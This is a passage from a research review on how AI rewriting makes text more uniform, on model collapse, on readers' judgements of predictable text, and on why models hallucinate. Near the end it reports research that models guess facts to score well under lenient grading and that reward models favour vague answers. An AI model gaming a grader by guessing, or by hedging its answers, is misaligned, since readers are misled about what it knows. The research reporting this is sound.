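| Llama 3, correct grammar | 0.0111 | 0.0069 |

The variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, and ten of these falls were statistically significant. It rose in the other case, where Llama corrected the grammar of research abstracts. The paper reports significant reductions of 21% to 50%. Variance is based on squared distances from the mean, so the typical distance shrank by 11% to 29%. The result concerns only complexity, and two stories with the same complexity score can differ in every other way.

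Sourati and colleagues also looked for this effect in published writing. They analysed about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 research abstracts by month, from 2018 to November 2023 for the news and to November 2024 for the others. They modelled the variance as a long-term trend, with a sudden jump when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and a change in the trend afterwards.

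After the launch, the trend turned downwards or fell faster in all three collections, but only the news articles showed a significant immediate drop. Average scores on the complexity measures rose over the same period, so the texts became more alike without becoming simpler.

The researchers also used a detector to estimate the share of each month's texts that were AI-written, and tested whether this share helped to predict later changes in variance. It did for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, and the Reddit test used the previous 20 months to predict each month, with only 83 months of data. Changes in who was posting could also have affected the variance.

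### Whether the meaning survives

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary issued when *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study that August, reports that writing became more similar "without changing the overall meaning". Sourati and colleagues found that 87% of the rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with their originals. Four of the researchers also compared 20 of the Reddit stories with their rewrites and rated their similarity of meaning at an average of 2.97 out of 3. However, Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that models significantly alter meaning.

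This is partly because the tasks were different. The student essays argued for or against something, so changing a few words could reverse the argument. The models also had an expert's criticisms to act on, and some prompts told them to add material. A model asked only to rephrase a story has less need to change what happens in it.

The two papers also differ in that one measured how close each rewrite was to its original, while the other measured the direction of the change and compared it with a student's revision. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two embeddings. If the embeddings of a thousand texts all move 18 degrees in the same direction, each rewrite stays close to its original, but the whole collection has shifted.

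Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same embedding program. *Voice Under Revision* had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, then compared the originals and rewrites using one of the programs behind the maps of student essays. Their average similarity was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The paper took this as confirmation that the models had mainly changed the style.

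A rewrite can stay similar to the original overall and still lose its details. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed a text from one to another until it had shrunk from about 195 words to about 50, yet its similarity to the original was still about 0.78. In Sourati and colleagues' paper, one sample rewrite, from a prompt that asked for a more concise text, begins "The straps binding me to the chair squeaked as I struggled". Most other rewrites of the same passage mention leather straps, the narrator's wrists and a wooden chair, so the original very probably did too. The concise opening keeps the straps and the chair but leaves out the leather, the wrists and the wood.

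### What a rewrite hides about its author

The way people write also gives information about them. In their second study, Sourati and colleagues collected speeches in the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and other texts by people whose traits they knew from questionnaires or public records. They trained programs to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied the same programs to AI rewrites. The scores below combine the share of a program's guesses that were right with the share of true cases it found. The last column shows how much of their advantage over random guessing the programs lost on the rewrites.

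| Trait | Original | Rewrite | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The errors were systematic. On rewritten text, the programs more often classified the author as an older person, a man or a Democrat. They also tended to predict stronger moral concerns and less empathy.

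The programs were trained on unedited writing, so part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar style of the rewrites. A program trained on rewrites might still find clues that these missed. The results show that a method that works on people's own writing becomes less reliable after a rewrite, but not that the rewrite removed the information.

The third study looked at individual words. In the original speeches, for instance, women used more words for negative emotions than men did, but this difference was no longer significant after rewriting. Other links survived. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after. Some of the losses that Sourati and colleagues report are very small. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns was already too weak to be a useful clue, and it fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical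 significance.

*Voice Under Revision* tested whether a rewrite could be traced to its source by style alone. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but did hardly better than chance on Claude's and Gemini's. All three models removed contractions, first-person pronouns and causal words such as "because", and used more abstract language. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not alter their direction.

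### Fewer surprises, but more varied words

Several studies have found that a text's vocabulary becomes more varied after a model rewrites it once. In the essay that introduced semantic ablation, Nastruzzi predicts that vocabulary becomes less varied as a model refines a text repeatedly, so one would expect some decline after a single rewrite.

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared 496 articles with rewrites meant to preserve their information. The rewrites had 6.5% lower average surprisal per word, but their words were longer, rarer and more varied. In *Voice Under Revision*, perplexity fell by between 4.5% and 22.6%, or roughly 0.07 to 0.37 bits per token, while vocabulary variety rose with all three models. The study used measures of variety that depend little on length, unlike the type-token ratio, which is higher in short texts because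 they have less room to repeat words.

These results are compatible because a word can be rare in the language as a whole but expected in its context. For example, "facilitate" is much rarer than "help" but unsurprising in a business report. When people tell a story, they repeat ordinary words such as "went" and "said". A model replaces some of these with less common synonyms that are predictable in polished prose.

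*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that light polishing by a model did not increase the variety of words, while full rewriting added 0.7 to 0.9 different words per 100 characters.

Cekini and colleagues also estimated the effect on readers, using a program trained on recordings of people's eye movements. The rewrites were shorter, so the program predicted slightly less total reading time for them, but it predicted more time per word. People read predictable words faster than rare, long ones. The estimate suggests that more predictable text is not always easier to read, though nobody timed people reading these articles.

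These changes also occur without greedy decoding, which Nastruzzi partly blames for them. *Voice Under Revision* repeated some of its rewrites at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, and the pattern was almost identical.

### Polishing the same text again and again

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase texts 15 times, each time starting from the previous version. One sentence describes a Senate rule that stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". Every version keeps the number 51, but by the seventh, "steamrolling the opposition" has become "dominating the minority". The eighth version changes "dominating" to "overpowering", and the ninth changes it back.

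This alternation was typical. To measure it, the researchers counted the characters they would have to change to turn one version into another, as a share of the text's length. Their score was

periodicity = 1 − average share changed between each version and the one two rounds earlier.

A score of 1 means the model alternates between exactly two versions. For English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and a small Qwen model 0.86. Repeatedly polishing whole paragraphs instead of paraphrasing them also gave 0.86. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the prompt or rotated among four models. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense.

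Repeated rewriting seems to make its largest changes early and then mostly swap synonyms back and forth, rather than cause a steady decline. However, Wang and colleagues' method encouraged repetition, because they generated ten candidates in each round and continued with the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. They also found that, over successive rounds, the model could more easily predict each version from the previous one. This shows that the process was settling down, but not that a reader would find the text less surprising.

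Facts can keep changing over many rounds of translation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated news articles, book summaries and film scripts from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one article, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds, a bus received a $50,000 fine. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation, and there was an explosion on the road.

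For news articles, Llama lost factual accuracy four to five times as fast with Thai as with French. Translation isn't polishing, but the example shows damage that the idea of semantic ablation doesn't cover. Precise but false details replaced the precise details of the original, and the explosion is more surprising than anything in the original. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the damage, so more cautious decoding protected the content in this task.

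Models can also delete details without putting generic wording in their place, as they did in *Lost Before Translation*, where the text became shorter. By contrast, when models clarified citizens' contributions to a public consultation in *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), the people who corrected the models' versions mainly removed unnecessary content.

Nastruzzi's prediction about repeated polishing is still untested. The experiments with many rounds of paraphrase and translation did not measure vocabulary variety, and the studies that measured it looked at only one rewrite. Those single-rewrite studies make a steady fall in variety from the first round unlikely, but they can't rule out a later fall. Researchers could easily test the prediction directly by having a model polish a few hundred texts 15 times and, after each round, measuring vocabulary variety, surprisal according to a separate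 model, and the number of original facts that remain.

### Editing a draft back into one's own style

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can fix a model's generic-sounding draft by editing it. The 81 participants worked on kinds of writing in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apologies. For some tasks, they wrote the text themselves. For others, they listed the details they wanted to include, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

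The researchers compared the texts using embeddings trained to recognise authors by their style. Editing made the drafts more like the person's own unassisted writing and less like the model's. The edited drafts were also closer to that person's style than to other people's, so the edits did more than make the text sound generally human. Some people changed "cozy" to "comfortable" or cut flowery praise down to "an amazing man". Others added clichés, typing errors or phrases from a traditional church eulogy. People reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts.

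The edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to that of the people who edited them. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than the same person's unassisted writing. The comparison may underestimate how close people came to their own style, because they wrote the unassisted texts for different tasks, and people write a eulogy differently from an apology. People may also have taken less care than they would in real life, because the details were made up to protect their privacy and nobody was going to receive the letters.

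On average, the participants judged their edited drafts to be as true to their own style as the texts they had written alone. They may have missed traces of the model's style, or the embeddings may reflect habits that people don't consider part of their voice. When Baumler and colleagues asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the draft unedited. Those who preferred to write alone cared more than the others about how original the drafts were, but no more about the effort of correcting the drafts' style.

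## Studies of people who write with AI help and of published text

Even if models keep giving the same answers, the people who use them might not write the same things, because writers can change, combine or ignore the ideas a chatbot gives them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this with an experiment that later studies have built on.

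They asked 293 people in the UK, not selected for writing skill, to write an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary, which the writers could not paste into their stories. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did so.

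Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Access to five ideas raised the average rating by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story was. Access to one idea raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had done badly on a short creativity test gained most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

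To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding and compared it with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the rest by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.10 points, so these increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

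These percentages are hard to interpret because a range depends only on the two most extreme stories. If the scores followed a bell curve, the range across about 95 scores would be roughly five standard deviations, and both increases would be about half a standard deviation. That is a moderate shift that would leave the two groups' scores overlapping heavily.

GPT-4's ideas seem to be the cause, because the assisted stories were also about 5% more similar to those ideas than the unaided stories were. But the experimenters sent GPT-4 the same request for every story with the same setting, so people who write their own prompts may get more varied ideas.

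Readers also found more surprising twists in the stories written with AI help, although these stories were more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use the model but the stories as a whole become less varied if everyone does.

### A base model and a feedback-trained one

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) provides early evidence that the kind of model matters. Padmakumar and He hired 38 people with writing or copy-editing experience to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a person wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject. Each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays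 it helped with.

| | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between essays' main points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points left after merging similar ones | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions (0 to 1) | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written without help. The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell the writers' words from the model's. The extra repetition came from the text InstructGPT supplied, while the phrases people wrote themselves were about as varied as when they worked alone. This fits Abdulhai and colleagues' finding that people who used a model lightly wrote essays much like those of people who used none.

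The comparison agrees with the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output. It can't show which part of post-training is responsible, because InstructGPT learned from example answers as well as from ratings. The GPT-3 group's results also lie between those of the other two groups, so a base model may have a small effect that 100 essays per group were too few to detect.

### Nineteen studies together

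*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies, found in a search covering 2022 to early 2026. Each study compared people using generative AI with people working without it, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), a news report that quotes both researchers. Many of the studies measured similarity with embeddings, and others had experts rate how varied the ideas were.

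AI use made people's work more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. A conference version of the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a random piece of AI-assisted work will score higher than a random unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held when the researchers varied their analysis, and selective publication of positive findings did not explain it.

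De Rooij and Biskjaer used a model that separates chance from differences within studies and differences between them, because one study can supply several results from the same participants, and these tend to agree. The type of task explained some of the variation. The effect was strongest when people looked for ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The analysis found no clear differences between these open tasks, writing and visual art.

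The review also found a small effect outside the laboratory, and signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. Dolan notes that only a few studies support either finding. The average also may not apply to text that a model mostly writes. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most research has tested AI as an assistant to a human writer, rather than a person helping an AI that does most of the writing.

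Studies of real work differ on what becomes more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) concludes that AI tools may standardise how people express their solutions without necessarily narrowing the strategies they choose. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose the opposite, that wording becomes more varied while ideas converge. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo's stories.

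Both could be right, because people use the tools for different things. Someone who already has a plan may only want help carrying it out, while an applicant without one may ask the model what to write about.

### AI's favourite words in the news

AI's effect on published text is harder to study because readers rarely know which writers used AI. Sourati and colleagues looked at whether texts became more or less uniform after ChatGPT appeared. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the words that models overuse.

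To find these words, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut them in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini continue each first half. Juzek then compared the first 12 tokens of each continuation with the first 12 of the real second half. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with this meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

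Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in news from before and after ChatGPT's release:

| | Change from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024 |
|---|---|
| Overused words, average of 34 languages | +15.1% |
| Comparison words, average of 34 languages | −4.5% |
| Overused words in Romanian | +88.9% |
| Overused words in German | +70.8% |
| Overused words in English | +25.5% |
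| Overused words in Japanese | −29.9% |
| Overused words in Persian | −33.2% |

The comparison words were ones the model and people used about equally often. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. When Juzek counted the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

The timing suggests that AI played a part but doesn't prove it. Many of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT's release. The news collection consists of shuffled sentences without details of their sources, so a change in which publications it includes could also raise or lower the counts.

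Even if AI caused the whole rise, the articles need not have lost any information. A reporter influenced by a model might write "The minister emphasised that the bridge will close on 3 May" instead of "The minister said that the bridge will close on 3 May", but both sentences include the minister, the bridge and the date.

A word that becomes 15% more common carries about 0.2 bits less each time it appears, but more frequent marker words can still make a text's vocabulary less predictable. Suppose reporters use "said" 99% of the time and "emphasised" 1% of the time. The entropy of that choice is 0.081 bits. If the share of "emphasised" rises to 1.15%, the entropy rises to 0.091 bits, because the split between the two verbs is more even. To detect lost information, researchers would have to compare articles with what the reporters knew, or with earlier drafts.

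### How much of the web is AI text

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for their AI detectors' errors, partly by testing the detectors on pages from before ChatGPT. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

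AI text was least common on the sites with the most important links from other sites, at 11.6% of pages, and most common on the least connected sites, at 27.5%. The figure was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was about 6% for government and university addresses (.gov and .edu) and 29.5% for .com.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined only newly published English-language websites. By mid-2025, a detector classified about 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Those sites had an average embedding similarity to one another of 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for the other sites. Both figures are low because the sites cover many subjects. The AI sites might also be more alike because people use AI more for certain kinds of site, such as marketing.

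In the same survey of American adults, 83% leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles are disappearing from the internet. Dolezal and colleagues found that sites' styles were somewhat more alike in months with more AI text, but the link was not statistically significant. With only 33 months of data, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

They also tested predictability by compressing the pages with gzip, a program that shortens repeated strings of characters. The pages did not become more compressible as AI text spread. This is a weak test because gzip can't detect an obvious idea in new wording, but the result is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that AI is filling the web with text that literally repeats itself.

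### How training on generated text loses rare items

Developers train new models on text from the web, so today's AI text may affect what later models can write. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the damage from this feedback *model collapse*. It begins with the loss of improbable items, the *tails* of the distribution. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die:

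1. Roll a fair die ten times. There is a 16% chance that no 2 comes up.
2. Make a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls. If there was no 2, its probability is now zero.
3. Roll the new die ten times and make a third die from the results. It may lose more numbers, but it can never get the 2 back.

Sampling errors are as likely to raise a number's probability as to lower it, so on average each number's probability stays the same from one die to the next. But once a number's probability drops to zero, it stays there, while a number that gains can still lose later. If the process goes on long enough, only one number is left.

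The chance that two rolls differ, a measure of variety, falls by a tenth per generation on average, from 83% on the first die to 75% on the second and about 10% after 20 generations. This is because each roll of the new die is a random pick from the ten recorded rolls. Two rolls have a one in ten chance of landing on the same record, in which case they must match. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as any two rolls of the old die.

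With a billion rolls per generation, overall variety would barely shrink. But an outcome with a probability of one in a billion would still have a 37% chance of not appearing in the first billion rolls. Sampling alone therefore removes little common content, even over many generations, but it can quickly remove a fact that appears on a single web page.

Unlike a die, a language model can give some probability to a sentence it has never seen, so a gap in the sample need not become permanent. It also makes errors that a die does not, because its size is limited and its training is imperfect.

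Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate an equally large dataset by continuing passages from those articles, and fine-tuned the next model on that dataset. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text that included a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

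Over the generations, more of the text became highly probable according to the first model, but some became so improbable that the first model would never have produced it. The models were both losing variety and adding errors. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which favours probable text, so some of the loss of variety may come from decoding. Another version of the experiment kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, and performance fell only slightly.

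### Whether the original text stays in the mix

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that new text on the web adds to the old text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple stories and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, each new model predicted the original kind of story less well. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the models did not get worse.

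A simplified model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, shows why. Each generation adds new random errors. If the training set keeps growing, the new data is only 1/i of the total by generation i, so it adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first generation did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. These are the approximate total errors, as multiples of the first generation's:

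| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | 10 | 100 |
| Latest generated data only, but more each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all generated data | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A model can lose details even when its average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. With accumulated data, later models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce less common details such as glasses and other accessories, even though the original pictures were still in the training set.

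A theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues, as summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), is more pessimistic: synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, even when only 0.1% of the training data is synthetic. This is consistent with the limit in the table, because an error can stay small and still stop shrinking. Researchers often disagree about whether a model has collapsed because they define collapse differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit.

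Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare content seriously, but they consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic because those predictions assume that developers throw away all their real data. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

The latest evidence suggests that real conditions are much closer to accumulation than to replacement. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the pages in the August 2026 crawl had no AI text, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers can still use older text. A page that contains some AI text may still be mostly human-written. People who publish AI text also often supply new facts in their prompts or correct the result, whereas the models in these experiments received no new information from people.

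Developers also try to keep unwanted AI text out of training data. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, list data cleaning, watermarking, rules for synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance". They prove that, in a simplified setting, such methods can work but can also fail.

There is still little direct evidence about collapse in large models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested mixtures of natural and synthetic text at a large scale, but for only one round of training, and collapse is supposed to build up over many rounds. Average error would also be a poor test for the first stage of collapse, since a model can lose many rare facts before its average error changes much.

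## When surprising text is better and when it is not

Losing rare words and facts is a fault only if readers are better off with them. Information theory can't determine whether they are, since random letters carry more information than English does, so researchers have asked readers.

### Too predictable or too surprising

People's ratings of generated text rise with its probability up to a point and then fall. To explain this, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that text seems human if it carries about as much information as natural language usually does:

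H − ε ≤ surprisal of the text ≤ H + ε.

H is the entropy of natural language for the task, and ε is a margin around it. Text with information content below H − ε should seem dull, and text above H + ε should be hard to follow.

They tested the idea on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, another early model. For each prompt, they drew 100 texts from the model to estimate H, and set ε to the standard deviation of such texts' surprisal. For example, if the draws averaged 600 bits with a standard deviation of 50, a story of 480 bits would count as too predictable. They then generated texts with a range of decoding rules, from beam search to plain draws. Five people rated each text from 0 to 7, judging stories on fluency and naturalness and summaries on quality and accuracy.

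Texts inside the range scored significantly higher than texts outside it. The human-written versions and the best-rated model texts had information content close to the entropy, while the worst-rated model texts carried much less information. The human version came first in 47% of cases and tied for first in another 16%.

This is good evidence that readers dislike very predictable text, but weak evidence about how they judge very surprising text. Most of the decoding rules favoured probable words, so fewer than 5% of the texts lay above the range. Many of the low-scoring texts were probably repetitive, unlike a modern chatbot's bland but fluent answers, because beam search makes models of that age loop. The raters also weren't asked whether a story was original or worth reading.

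The total also doesn't show where the surprise is. A story could reach 600 bits with one paragraph of misprints and nothing else unexpected. The test also makes sense only with a model whose probabilities roughly match human writing. A chat model that draws from its own probabilities will produce long texts close to its own entropy, however bland they are.

### Readers who don't know the author

Porter and Machery (2024) ran the best-known blind comparison, in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. It used poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of famous poets, including Chaucer, Dickinson and Plath. According to Smithsonian magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations. They did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, because they took the imitations for human work more often than the real poems.

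Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia reports that those who knew nothing about who wrote the poems rated the AI poems more favourably than the human ones. People who believed a poem came from AI gave it lower ratings on 13 qualities, whether or not they were right.

Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and therefore easier for non-experts to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the real poems for incoherence. If so, predictability helped the AI poems with these readers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) judged the same poems harshly in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. His judgement is compatible with that of the non-experts, because a rhyme that a specialist has seen many times may be fresh to someone who rarely reads poetry.

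*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) tested newer models against stronger human competition. Three chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers with a master's degree in creative writing (an MFA) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The judges, 28 readers with MFA training and a group of college-educated general readers, did not know who had written each excerpt.

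Both groups preferred the AI excerpts to the experts' after the researchers fine-tuned a model on the author's books. General readers preferred them by a wider margin, which matches the pattern in the poetry study, where simpler verse pleased non-experts. AI detectors flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that were only prompted, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning of this kind still teaches a model to write probable text, but it changes which text is probable. An author's odd turns of phrase are rare in English generally but common in that author's books, so a model fine-tuned on the books will produce them often. This supports Stech's argument that the problem with AI prose is a poor fit to a particular writer, rather than predictability in general. It is weaker evidence about originality, because the human writers were also imitating someone else, and a 450-word excerpt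 has little room for a plot or an argument.

### Where expected wording helps

Meister and colleagues cite many studies in which people needed more effort to process words that carried more information. A reader who wants to get something done has good reason to avoid that effort.

A good repair manual combines predictable wording with exact content that the reader doesn't already know. In the instruction "tighten the bolt to 12 newton metres", nearly all the information a mechanic needs is in the number. If the writer avoided repetition by calling the same part a bolt, a fastener or a fixing, each a third of the time, every mention would carry another 1.58 bits, none of them about the machine, and the mechanic might start looking for a second part. Models tend to make vocabulary more varied when they rewrite a text, which would be a fault here. But a model that changed "to 12 newton metres"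 to "firmly" would do far more harm.

Titles of research papers also serve a practical purpose. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared human and AI titles for 50 papers from leading medical journals. They chose the AI title 61.8% of the time, and 16 of the 21 preferred the AI titles overall. This shows that expert authors' wording is not always worth keeping over a model's, though the raters may have preferred the AI titles because they were clearer or catchier, rather than more predictable.

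### Facts that appear only once

Details such as the 12 newton metres help only if they are right, and a model relying on its memory is most likely to be wrong about rare details. The explanation builds on Alan Turing's statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

Suppose ten posts about lunch mention soup three times, noodles twice, pizza twice, and dumplings, curry and an omelette once each. Three of the ten posts name a dish that no other post names. Any of the ten could have arrived last, and if one of those three had, it would have named a new dish. So the chance that the next post names a new dish is about 3 in 10.

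*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies this to *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as facts. A *calibrated* model is one whose probabilities match how often things occur in its source. If new facts make up 30% of the source, the model will also produce facts it has never seen about 30% of the time. But when nothing in the training data indicates which unseen facts are true, most of these will be inventions, because there are far more false possibilities than true ones. The paper proves that, with high probability,

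hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7 ÷ √n,

where n is the size of the training sample. For example, take a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million posts about who ate what, when, where and why. Half the posts state a fact that appears nowhere else, and for each true fact there are a million possible false ones. The bound is then 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so the model will invent at least 49% of the lunches it describes.

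The titles of books and articles, by contrast, rarely appear only once, because other texts usually cite them many times. There is therefore no statistical reason for a model to make them up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts mention it. The paper again derives a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once, such as a birthday mentioned in a single text.

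The miscalibration term means that a model can invent less by giving rare facts a lower probability than they have in its sources. This would also make it write fewer specifics than people do, so some of the surprise may be lost in making models more accurate. Raising the temperature would reduce that accuracy, because a model that names more unusual facts from memory will also name more false ones.

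### The safety of a vague answer

A model that doesn't know a fact can guess, admit that it doesn't know, or give a vaguer answer. Suppose somebody asks for the birth date of a little-known engineer, and every day in a period of 100 years is equally likely as far as the reader knows. The chances of being right in this table are invented:

| Answer | Chance it is right | Information if right |
|---|---|---|
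| The decade | 90% | 3.3 bits |
| The year | 35% | 6.6 bits |
| The exact day | 2% | 15.2 bits |

The most informative answer is also the most likely to be wrong. Whether a model learns to give that answer or a safer one depends on how developers grade the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* partly attributes false answers to grading that rewards guessing. If a test asks for an exact date and awards one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average. "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model can expect a higher score if it always guesses.

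A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, guessing pays only when

chance of being right > c ÷ (1 + c).

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if a wrong answer loses three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. If the question also allows less exact answers, the penalty favours giving the decade instead of the exact year, because the decade is usually right and still looks like an answer.

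Ratings of longer texts may have the same effect. A rater who checks an answer can catch a false date, but is less likely to notice a missing date. This, together with the raters' taste for familiar text, would favour vague prose even if every rater cared about accuracy. It might also explain part of the reward models' preference for vague answers, though nobody has separated the two causes.

These reasons for being vague don't apply when a model edits a draft. The draft gives the price of the uncle's car and the distance to the clinic, so the model only has to copy them. Replacing "nine kilometres" with "long distances" doesn't reduce the risk of error. The same applies when a model answers from a document or search result that states the fact.

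The newest models also make fewer plain errors. Ethan Mollick (2026), who used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple mistakes or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression, but if it is right, developers now have more room to let models be specific.

### How probable steps lead to a surprising result

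Language models have also produced some of the most unexpected results in recent mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns *polyhedra*, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. According to the conjecture, the number of edges on the shortest path between any two corners is always bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions.

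Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains why specialists cared. The *simplex method*, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of constraints, traditionally moves from corner to corner of the shape those constraints define. If some shapes have no short route between corners, this version can't always be fast. OpenAI also released an algorithm for such problems that settles the field's other big open question, whether the number of arithmetic steps can stay within a polynomial limit that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

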